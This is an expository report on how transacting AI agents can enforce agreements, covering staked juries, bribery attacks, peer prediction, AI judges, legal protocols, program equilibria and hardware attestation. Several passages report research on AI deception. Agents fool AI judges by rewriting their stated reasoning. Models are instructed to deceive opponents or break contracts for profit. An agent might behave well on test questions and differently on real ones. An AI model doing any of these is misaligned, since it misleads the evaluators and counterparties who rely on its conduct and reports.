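Outsiders can judge quality, but they need a reason to do it carefully. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out that anonymous jurors on a fixed fee can vote at random to avoid the effort of reading the evidence. Kleros, a dispute service launched in 2018, instead pays jurors for agreeing with each other. Its example is a dispute over a couple of hundred dollars between a freelancer and a client who finds the work poor.

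In *Accord*, Schuh (2026) describes a similar design for the Solana blockchain and works through a dispute over 2,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Prospective jurors each lock a stake of at least 1,000 units, and the system draws three at random, with larger stakes more likely to be chosen. Each juror first publishes a hash of their vote and reveals the vote later, so that jurors can't copy each other. The fee is 5 USDC per juror. A juror who votes against the final ruling loses 200 units of stake, and the other jurors share those units and all the fees.

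If the stakes are also in USDC and nobody appeals, a juror earns 5 USDC when all three jurors agree, earns 107 when it is in a majority of two, and loses 200 when it is alone, so it does best by voting for the side it expects the majority to choose.

#### Honest and dishonest equilibria

If each juror expects the others to vote for the truth, voting for the truth is the best reply, and reading the evidence is profitable. Suppose the other two jurors each vote correctly with probability 0.8, independently. A juror that reads the evidence and is also right 80% of the time gains about 5 on average, while one that flips a coin loses 32.

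The same payments can also sustain voting that ignores the evidence. If the other jurors always side with the client, a juror that sides with a deserving seller loses 200. If the others flip coins, reading the evidence doesn't help predict their votes, so flipping a coin is also a best reply. Jurors on a coin-flipping panel still earn almost 5 each on average, because lost stakes only move between them.

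The argument for the honest equilibrium is that truth is a focal point, the answer people choose when each must guess the others' choice without communicating. This is plausible when the evidence is clear, but when the evidence is unclear, jurors may converge on something easier to see, such as the length of the report. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros* discusses the risk that jurors settle on whatever the least sophisticated among them would choose.

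Appeals in Schuh's design enlarge the panel from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and finally 31. If jurors are right 60% of the time and err independently, this raises the chance of a correct majority from 65% to 87%. But if they are right only 40% of the time, because the question is misleading or too technical, the larger panel lowers it from 35% to 13%.

#### Bribery

A briber must buy the votes of two of the three jurors. Each will want at least the fee of 5 plus the 200 it would lose if an appeal overturned the verdict, so the first panel costs about 410, far less than the 2,000 in dispute. If the loser keeps appealing, the briber must buy 30 votes over four panels, for 6,150. But the loser doesn't have to appeal, and Schuh notes that the briber could pay it not to. Secret voting offers limited protection because a juror can prove its vote to the briber by revealing what it hashed.

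In a p + ε attack, a briber promises jurors compensation plus a little extra, but only if they vote as asked and their verdict loses. Each juror then does better by voting as asked, whatever the others do. If all the jurors accept, the bribed verdict wins and the briber pays nothing.

Appeals weaken this attack because a juror that holds out alone and is vindicated on appeal collects the whole reward of its round. In Schuh's example, the briber would have to outbid a reward of 415. However, Kleros' *Cryptoeconomic Deep Dive Doges on Trial* observes that the prospect of an appeal also makes a bribe more attractive, because jurors know that their own votes will not settle the case.

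An attacker can also acquire stake. With a quarter of the stake, it has a 16% chance of controlling a randomly drawn panel of three, and about a 0.1% chance of controlling a panel of 31. Without a random draw, large holders have more power. UMA, for example, settles questions by token-weighted vote. According to Schuh, a single actor with about 25% of the votes in UMA changed the outcome of a $7 million betting market in March 2025. A juror may also hold several identities, which makes its share of the stake harder to see.

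#### Kleros in practice

Schuh reported more than 1,000 Kleros disputes since 2019, and Kleros (2025) reported 100 cases on the test version of its new system by September 2025. These figures do not show how often the juries were right. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, and called it a conjecture that the truth is Kleros's focal point.

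Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Decentralised Justice*, report that disputes usually take days or weeks. They also report that some jurors treat the work mainly as an investment, that wealthier participants often dominate juror pools, and that jurors in small specialised pools can coordinate their votes. Such coordination matters for technical work by agents because few jurors may be competent to judge it.

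In Schuh's example, the jury costs 15 USDC and takes about four days. A buyer would not pay 15 USDC to recover the 10 it paid for the research report, so the loser should pay the jury. If each side locks 15 USDC to cover this fee and the jury is right 90% of the time, a buyer who disputes a worthless report gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5 USDC on average, while one who disputes a good report loses 12.5. The buyer's threat to dispute a worthless report is credible as long as the jury is right more than 60% of the time. Disputes should then be rare, but each side has to lock more than the price of the job.

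### Peer prediction

Paying jurors to agree with each other discourages them from giving unusual verdicts. Suppose 90% of reports are good, and a juror who reads one judges it correctly 80% of the time. A juror who thinks a report is bad should still expect a second juror to call it good, with probability 0.62. A juror paid only for agreement will therefore call it good too.

Peer prediction corrects this by rewarding a verdict for how much it helps to predict somebody else's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses such a rule to evaluate and train language models. The score for one answer is the logarithm of the probability of another answer given the first, minus the logarithm of its probability without it. For the two evaluators, with natural logarithms, this gives:

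| | Other says "good" | Other says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator says "good" | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Evaluator says "bad" | −0.18 | 0.39 |

Agreement on the rarer verdict earns more because it is less likely to be a coincidence. If the other evaluator is honest, an evaluator that thinks the report is bad can expect 0.037 for saying so and −0.036 for calling it good. Honesty is also better for an evaluator that thinks the report is good. This works without anyone knowing the report's true quality, though someone has to estimate the probabilities. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, language models estimate them, and the method also scores the models on how well they predict the answers.

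Two evaluators can still cheat by agreeing to always say "bad", which earns each of them 0.39 every time. The operator can remove this profit by recalculating the probabilities from many past verdicts. A verdict that never varies predicts nothing, so its score falls to zero. But the evaluators could instead agree to call a report good if it has an even number of pages and bad otherwise. Their verdicts would then predict each other perfectly without depending on the report's quality.

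The incentive is also weak. Honest reading earns only 0.019 more on average than saying "good" without reading. If reading costs 0.5, the operator must multiply all scores by about 27 to make it worthwhile. A single verdict can then cost an evaluator 5 or earn it 10.6, as much as the seller earns for the whole report. Kleros (2026) is investigating a milder combination, in which signals from the other jurors determine how much stake a juror risks, so that honest jurors lose less in ambiguous cases.

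### AI judges

An AI model can read a report in seconds for a small fraction of a jury's fee. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes models that judge only the material they receive from agents that gather further evidence and check it. For the research job, a model given only the report can assess whether it is clear and consistent, and an agent can also open the cited documents and look for the figures.

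AI judges may be accurate enough for small jobs. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), people checked 150 of an AI judge's assessments of other agents' work and found 89.3% of them correct. If a judge caught 89.3% of worthless reports and wrongly rejected 10.7% of good ones, a seller who cheated would lose 10 × (0.893 − 0.107) = 7.86 in expected payment and save only 6, so escrow would be enough without a bond. However, the overall figure does not show how many errors were of each kind, and nobody in the study stood to gain from a wrong verdict.

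A seller can mislead an AI judge because it controls much of what the judge reads. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) changed only the reasoning that agents gave for their actions, not the actions or their results. This made AI judges substantially more likely to conclude that the agents had succeeded. Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning, giving them more computation and making them follow a scoring guide did not fully solve the problem. In the research job, cheating becomes profitable again if more than 29% of worthless reports pass. The judge should therefore see the report and its sources, but not the seller's account of how it did the work.

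AI judges have other weaknesses that are easy to exploit. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) lists known biases towards longer answers, answers in a certain position and the judge's own output. A seller could pad its report, or write it with the same model that will judge it. The low error rate of the judge model in CT-Bench offers little reassurance here, because the model only had to decide whether a contract covered a move on a small board.

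#### The choice of model

*The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, written by three people from Kleros and published by Wolters Kluwer, compares AI models on 99 real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The models received the same rules as the Kleros jurors who had already decided these cases.

| Judge | Rulings for the customer, out of 99 |
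|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 |

Opus 4.7's rulings were closer to the human jurors' than ChatGPT 5.5's were. Opus 4.8 ruled differently from Opus 4.7 in 11 cases, 10 of them in favour of the company, Lemon, because it required customers to prove more. In one case, somebody had charged about $60 to a card unused since 2022, and Lemon had no evidence that the customer had authorised the charge. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer, but Opus 4.8 ruled for Lemon.

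Nobody established the correct answers, so the comparison shows only that whoever chooses the model can influence the result, not which model judged best. A deal should therefore name the exact model version, its instructions and a replacement in case the developer withdraws it. Wolters Kluwer recommends panels of several models, which are much cheaper than panels of people. Panels of models help only to the extent that their members make different mistakes, and a trick that fools one may fool the rest. The parties must also trust whoever runs the models to report their verdicts honestly.

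Professional arbitrators use AI more cautiously. According to AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in, and a human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft decision.

### Legal recourse

Courts and arbitrators can weigh evidence that no program can check, and can order a losing party to pay more than it locked up in advance. But they need to know what the agents agreed to and whom the agents acted for. The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a software company, launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 to provide a record of both. *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (American Arbitration Association, 2026) lists Google, IBM and Circle among the founding contributors.

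Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* sets out four levels, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | What the record adds | What a party can then show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms at a known web address | The other side could have read them |
| 2 | A hash of the terms, tied to the transaction | Which text applied |
| 3 | The buyer's digital signature on that hash | The buyer's key accepted the text |
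| 4 | Dispute method, jurisdiction and contacts | Where to bring a claim |

The escrow contract for the research job can also store the hash, which links the legal text to the code and lets an arbitrator compare what the program did with what the parties wrote. If the program pays 10 for a worthless report because of a faulty test, the text can still entitle the buyer to a refund.

The protocol does not collect that refund. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. The law is also unsettled. American statutes recognise contracts that electronic agents form, but according to Appendix E no binding authority has decided whether an agent's dealings at the first level commit its owner. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) noted that courts had yet to apply the law of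 agency to autonomous AI systems. The Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises a paper by the Association's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman, who expect courts to apply old doctrines with costly and unpredictable results. The Association provides arbitration, so it has an interest in agents adopting formal dispute procedures.

#### Agents that follow the law

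Winning a judgment does a buyer little good if the seller's agent hides the seller's money. An agent told only to make its owner richer might do that, or give the arbitrator false evidence. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents to obey human laws. If both sides' agents refused to cheat creditors or deceive courts, each side could more safely rely on a promise it might later have to enforce.

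The original proposal would give agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether this idea has a sound legal basis and is technically feasible. The immediate difficulty for two agents about to trade is proving that they follow the law. A buyer cannot assume that a seller's agent does, because the models that Sajja and colleagues tested often broke contracts when doing so was profitable. A neutral inspector could examine both agents in confidence, but the parties would then rely on a trusted third party again.

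#### Where the law does not reach

Buyers whose claims are too small for a lawsuit can sometimes combine them. Where the law allows it, 1,000 buyers whom a seller has cheated out of 10 each could assign their claims to one claimant, who could pursue 10,000. This works only if the buyers find each other and can show that they dealt with the same owner. Combining claims also does not speed up proceedings. Even in the four days that Schuh's jury needs, a seller that finishes a job every minute could cheat on another 5,760 jobs.

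According to Appendix E, countries enforce foreign arbitration awards more widely than foreign court judgments because of a treaty, the New York Convention. Consumer law can still override the terms the agents accepted. A signature shows only that somebody used a key, not who controls it or whether the owner authorised the deal.

If no one can find an agent's owner, the injured party can collect an arbitration award only from money the agent has already locked. The parties can name the arbitrator as the evaluator of an escrow under ERC-8183, so that the contract carries out the arbitrator's decision. The injured party can then recover at most what the escrow and any bond contain without finding the owner, but both sides must trust the arbitrator.

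## Conditional commitments between agents that can read each other's programs

Two agents in the prisoner's dilemma would both cooperate if each could bind itself to cooperate only if the other does. Taken literally, these promises are circular, because each agent's action depends on the other's. The agents can avoid this circularity by sharing the programs that will choose their actions. Each program can then take the other's text as input, so the condition refers to a text that already exists rather than an action not yet taken.

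Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004. In his version of a game, the players choose programs instead of actions. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs for those actions. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it, character for character, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so that player gets at most 1. In the ordinary game, a player could get 3 by defecting against a cooperating partner.

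The idea existed before it was named. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in works by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998).

In the research job, the buyer and seller have different roles, so each program checks for a specific partner program instead of a copy of itself. If the other program matches the agreed text, the buyer's program pays 10 and the seller's program does the work. A seller that submits any other program earns 0 instead of 4, and a buyer that does so gains 0 instead of 5.

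The comparison covers every character, so even a change that has no effect on what a program does can prevent cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an added comment. The original defects against the commented version, and both players get 1. Two firms could agree to use one published program, but cooperation would stop as soon as one installed an update. A program could also carry a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to examine every candidate in advance.

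### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to its partner's behavior rather than the wording of the partner's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes one called FairBot, which searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Arithmetic is enough because numbers can encode programs and proofs. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

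The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and the other decides by the same kind of proof search, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. For any statement P, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

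1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Each FairBot's search then finds a proof that the other cooperates.
3. By its own code, each FairBot therefore cooperates, so P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the two programs' code, so the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, they prove P.

A proof of P exists, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The argument does not require the two programs to have the same text, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

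A search through all possible proofs may never end, so a usable FairBot can only check proofs up to some length limit. Critch showed in 2019 that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

#### The choice of default

A designer might prefer a friendlier program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that FairBot defects against this program, which cooperates, so FairBot gets 3 and the friendlier program gets 0.

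The argument uses a symmetry. In the proof system, swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into the friendlier program and vice versa. Two programs that mirror each other in this way and have the same search limit must take opposite actions against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. A program should therefore defect unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate.

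#### Partners that cooperate unconditionally

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring, before it cooperates, a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against programs that always cooperate.

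PrudentBot runs its second proof search with an additional axiom stating that the original axioms are consistent. To prove that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search finds no proof, and the original axioms can't establish that without assuming their own consistency.

#### The cost of searching

Duclaux and colleagues call even the length-limited search computationally impractical. They proved what their programs do instead of running them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) also point out, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program that contains a large neural network.

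### Cooperation by simulation

Running a program is often easier than proving something about it. But if two programs each start by simulating the other, the simulations nest forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

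When two such programs meet, each layer of simulation has probability ε of being the last. The innermost program cooperates, the program simulating it copies that move, and each outer layer does the same until both real programs cooperate. *Robust program equilibrium* compares the rule to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

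A program that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε. It would get 2 by cooperating, so defecting is no better as long as ε is at most 1/2. Cooperating only some of the time doesn't help either if ε is below 1/2, because a program that cooperates with probability p averages 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε), which is then highest at p = 1.

| ε | Average payoff of a defector | Average number of nested simulations |
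|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The last column is (1 − ε)/ε. A smaller ε protects better against defectors but takes more computation.

Simulating the opponent works better when it only has to make a decision than when it has to do work. To simulate an honest seller through the whole research job, the buyer would have to spend the 6 on computing time and data, and would then already have the report. The method also fails if the opponent can tell a simulation from the real game, for example by checking a clock or trying to reach the internet, because it could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

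#### More than two players

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. At ε = 0.1, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the number of simulations usually grows without end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, would keep the number down, but Cooper and colleagues give a game in which this doesn't work. Two players can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves, and a third can punish either of them by transferring 3 from one to the other. If the third player simulates one of them and sees it defect, that player may have cheated first or may be punishing the other for cheating, so the third doesn't know whom to punish.

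Cooper and colleagues instead let all programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary rounds came before the current one. Each program simulates all the players in those earlier rounds, so every chain of simulations ends at the first round. These programs can sustain nearly every outcome that programs comparing texts can. Simulation without shared randomness can't sustain the full range in every game, but it can in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the three-player game above.

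#### Compatibility

Owners who don't coordinate may choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that proof-based programs and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other. The table gives the average payoff of each row's program, with ε = 0.1.

| | Exact-copy program | FairBot | PrudentBot | Simulating program | Always cooperates | Always defects |
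|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulating program | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

The simulating program sometimes cooperates even with a defector, so the original PrudentBot would wrongly treat it as exploitable and defect against it. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only that the opponent's probability of defecting against a defector meet a threshold, set no higher than 1 − ε.

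### The range of possible agreements

The exact-copy program can support much more than mutual cooperation. By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, as Cooper and colleagues state it, players can reach a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if those payoffs are feasible and individually rational. The same conditions are familiar from repeated games, but here feasible payoffs must come from choices the players make independently, possibly at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, individual rationality means that each player gets a payoff of at least 1.

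Suppose that, when the two programs recognise each other's text, the first always cooperates and the second cooperates with probability 0.6. Their average payoffs are 1.2 and 2.4 respectively. This is also an equilibrium, because a player that switches to any other program makes its partner defect and so gets at most 1. The players don't need a statistical test to check whether the second keeps to 0.6, because the probability is written in its program.

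Kalai and colleagues generalised the idea in 2010 from programs to abstract commitment devices, which choose an action according to the devices that the other players have chosen. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes how the resulting folk theorems work. Each device plays its part in a target outcome if the others have committed to theirs, and punishes them if they haven't. Conditional commitments reach such outcomes in a single round because the punishment is already in the program when the other side chooses, whereas the folk theorem for repeated games requires patient players and many rounds.

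### Disclosing information on conditions

Agents can also fail to agree because one of them knows something the other doesn't. Suppose a good report is worth 15 to the buyer and costs the seller 6 with probability 0.8 or 12 with probability 0.2, and only the seller knows which. The buyer makes a single offer, and the seller accepts any price that leaves it a profit of at least 1. If the buyer offers 7, it gains 8 whenever the seller accepts, an average of 6.4. If it offers 13, the seller always accepts, but the buyer gains only 2. The buyer therefore offers 7, and a seller with a cost of 12 refuses, even though both would gain from a trade at 13.

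The expensive seller could prove its cost by showing signed invoices, but the invoices name its data supplier. A buyer that knew the supplier could buy from it directly, and the seller would then lose 5 in future business. Showing the invoices would earn the seller at most 3 on this job, so it does not show them.

Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional as well. The seller's program hands over the invoices only if the buyer's program will pay 13 for a proven cost of 12 and use the invoices for nothing else. The expensive seller now gains 1 instead of 0, and the buyer's average gain rises from 6.4 to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8.

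One example is a dispute between two countries over territory. One country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. It therefore refuses inspection, and the countries fight. If the other side can bind itself not to exploit the weak point, inspection becomes safe and both countries avoid the losses of war.

Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can reach any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could expect, given its private information, if the others punished it. These outcomes include efficient ones that agents can't reach without verifiable disclosure, because one of them would gain by lying. If one agent breaks the agreement, the others keep sharing information with each other but withhold it from that agent.

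The theorem assumes that nobody can disclose false information, so the invoices must carry signatures the seller can't forge. The invoices must also stay inside the buyer's program. If the buyer's owner can read them, a promise written into the program doesn't protect the seller.

### Objections

#### Many equilibria remain

Like the folk theorem for repeated games, the one for program equilibria does not determine the price. If the buyer's program pays no more than 7 and the seller's accepts no less than 14, there is no deal and both get 0. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in games beyond the prisoner's dilemma, programs like FairBot leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem.

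Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues tested whether agents would settle on it, using a library of eight programs and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, full defection, and a mixture in which players cooperated with each other 61% of the time. They then simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of populations in a variant with ten programs. This is encouraging for agents whose owners copy successful programs, but the researchers chose the programs, and none could bargain for a larger share.

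#### Threats become credible

Leskelä warns in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that commitments also make threats more feasible, which could cause large losses for agents with almost any goals.

The seller's threat to send an unpaid report to the buyer's competitors was empty when it was only words. The threat works if the seller's program will carry it out automatically and the buyer can read that program. It enforces the agreed price of 10, but it would equally enforce a sudden demand for 11.5, because the buyer gets 3.5 by paying and only 3 by refusing.

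The buyer can defend itself with a program that never pays more than the agreed price, whatever the seller threatens. A seller that reads this program before choosing its own has no reason to include the threat, because carrying it out would cost the seller 2 and bring in nothing. The defence fails if the seller has already committed to the threat, since its program will carry it out anyway.

#### Agents may race to commit first

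The order of commitment also matters in ordinary bargaining. A buyer that first commits to paying exactly 7 leaves the seller a choice between a gain of 1 and nothing, and a seller that first commits to a price of 14 leaves the buyer the same choice. Whoever commits first takes 8 of the joint gain of 9, so both hurry. If both commit at the same moment, they lose all 9. Hurrying also leaves each agent less time to check what it is committing to.

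The parties can reduce the advantage of speed by exchanging hashes of their programs before revealing the code, as Schuh's jurors do with their votes. This doesn't help against an owner that bound itself before the exchange began and made sure the other side knew.

An agent can also make it unprofitable for the other side to commit first. Suppose the seller considers an even split fair, which means a price of 10.5 and a gain of 4.5 each. Its program accepts a price of 7 only with probability 0.55, so a buyer that commits to 7 expects 0.55 × 8 = 4.4, less than the 4.5 it would get at the fair price. The same program can accept a price of 10 with probability 0.89, so a small disagreement about what is fair rarely prevents a deal. But the seller must bind itself to this rule where buyers can see it, because once the buyer is irrevocably committed to 7, the seller would earn more by accepting.

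#### Large models are hard to read

Leskelä doubts that future AI systems will be transparent enough to make such commitments. If developers keep training large models instead of designing them from parts they understand, the systems may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. Advanced systems might later rebuild themselves to be easier to read, because trustworthy partners get better deals. Even then, Leskelä notes, a system could have secretly arranged something in its surroundings before becoming transparent.

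However, programs may not need complete transparency to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues gave each of their eight programs only partial information about its opponent, and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. Each program cooperated if it was sufficiently confident of facing a suitable partner. When programs required 80% confidence, and the information came from comparing how programs behave, every equilibrium was full defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. A transparency of 0.14 was enough when programs required 50% confidence, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

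Another reply is that a language model can write a short, readable program and bind itself to that program's decision, so nobody has to interpret the model. This works for choosing whether to pay, but not for the research, which the seller's model must do itself.

### Language models that submit programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write such programs. They first gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% after they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models made more mistakes on programs that use random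 numbers, as the simulating program does.

That accuracy would be high enough to deter defection in the one-off game. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever it judges that the other program will, and is right 88% of the time about both kinds of program. A program that cooperates then averages 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, and one that defects averages 1 + 2 × 0.12 = 1.24. Cooperating gives the higher average as long as accuracy is above 75%. But the 239 programs came from a public research library, and nobody had written them to fool a language model. A defector could test many disguises and submit the one that works best.

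In the second experiment, Kimi K2, an open model, wrote programs for both sides of two games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can collect their own coins or take the other's. Each pair of programs played ten rounds, and then the model on each side read the other's code and rewrote its own. Each run repeated this cycle ten times. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

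The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not earn substantially more than they did. Agents told not to deceive lost only moderate amounts to deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which type would spread if successful types multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

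These results are weaker evidence about conditional commitment than they might appear. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten meetings and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation in repeated games without reading any code. One model also wrote all the programs, and developers have released much stronger models since. A test of program equilibrium itself would need a game that the agents play only once.

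Hutter's 2020 experiments provide earlier evidence from learning agents that could see each other's strategies. According to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, the agents did not converge to cooperation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reports that they did when they used two learning methods that account for how the opponent will adapt. Both accounts can be true if ordinary learning methods failed to produce cooperation.

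### The program shown and the program that acts

Suppose two owners each display FairBot but can secretly run something else. An owner that runs a defector gets 3 rather than 2, because its partner still reads FairBot and cooperates. Both owners have this incentive, so both run defectors and get 1.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. A player has undetectable deviations if it can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the deviating player chooses. If both players can do this, program equilibria in which neither randomises between programs produce only the Nash equilibria of the original game. This is because a secret replacement doesn't change how the other player's program responds, so each player can choose its best reply as if there were no programs to read. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect.

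Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing a program without seeing its code leaves the same gap. If the buyer tries the seller's agent on sample questions, the agent can behave well on those and differently on any question it recognises as real.

When a smart contract acts on its own ledger, the code that the parties read there is the code that moves the money. But the seller's research happens on a computer that the buyer can't see. For that part of the job, conditional commitment assumes that the program the seller shows is the one that acts, that nobody changes it after the buyer has read it, and that its owner can't overrule it. Barasz and colleagues list the perfectly reliable exchange of source code among the most artificial features of their model. Unless the seller's machine provides evidence of what it is running, the buyer has to take the seller's word for it.

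## Proving which program an agent is running

A buyer that wants more than the seller's word can ask for evidence from special hardware showing which program is running on the seller's machine, or for a cryptographic proof that an answer came from a particular model. Neither shows how an agent's neural network will behave on the next job if it encounters a situation that nobody has tested.

### Remote attestation

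Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, known as an enclave or trusted execution environment. The machine's owner and operating system can neither read nor change what is inside. *Conditional Recall* lists versions from Intel, AMD and ARM. In remote attestation, the processor gives a distant party signed evidence of what the enclave contains. For the research job, the procedure has six steps:

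1. The seller's owner loads the agent's program into an enclave. Before the program starts, the processor computes a hash of its code and starting data, called the measurement.
2. The program creates a public key, with which others can encrypt messages to it, and a private key for reading them. The private key never leaves the enclave.
3. The buyer sends a new random number.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and the public key together, using a signing key inside the chip. The manufacturer has certified that this signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
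5. The buyer checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects.
6. The buyer encrypts its order with the public key, so that only the measured program can read it.

Without the random number, the owner could send old evidence after switching to another program. The owner could also attest one program and answer with another if the signed message did not include the public key.

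A buyer can use the measurement only if it knows which program the hash belongs to. To find out, it must compile the published source code and get the same hash, or trust someone who has. Like the character-by-character comparison in Tennenholtz's exact-copy program, a matching hash shows that two programs are identical, so the check fails after any update.

An agent built on a language model also has weights, instructions and tools. The measured program should hash these as it loads them, and stop if the hashes differ from those written in its code. Otherwise the buyer has proof only that the agent is running a program that will run whatever model the owner supplies. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which therefore need the same protection. *Conditional Recall* cites measurements on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs in which this protection slowed the work by no more than 7%.

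### Proofs of a model's computation

A provider can also prove mathematically, without special hardware, that a stated model produced a stated answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the answer, W the weights, x the prompt and r the seed that determines the model's random choices. The client has to influence the seed, because a provider that could choose it freely could generate many answers, send the one that suited it best, and still prove truthfully that the model had produced that answer.

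The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that it cannot later match to different weights. It runs the model, records the intermediate results and commits to those as well. It must then prove that each result follows from the earlier ones.

The prover combines the model's steps into claims that two polynomials are equal, because checking every step separately would be as much work as running the model. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so checking them at one random point almost always exposes a false claim. With degree 3 and 2<sup>124</sup> possible points, a false claim passes with probability at most 3/2<sup>124</sup>. The point comes from a hash of the prover's earlier messages, so the prover cannot pick a convenient one.

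The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime, so a prover could pass off a false result as correct. If the prime were 7, a prover could claim that 3 × 5 is 1, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1. Solberg's prime is about 2 billion, and Sable prevents such false claims by keeping every quantity in its equations below that prime.

#### The integer version of the model

Models usually compute with floating-point numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of additions and how many requests the server handles at once. A tiny rounding difference can change one token (a word or part of a word), and with it every later token. Sable and FlashProve (a prototype from the AI company Anthropic) therefore produce proofs for an integer version of the model, and the provider must run that version.

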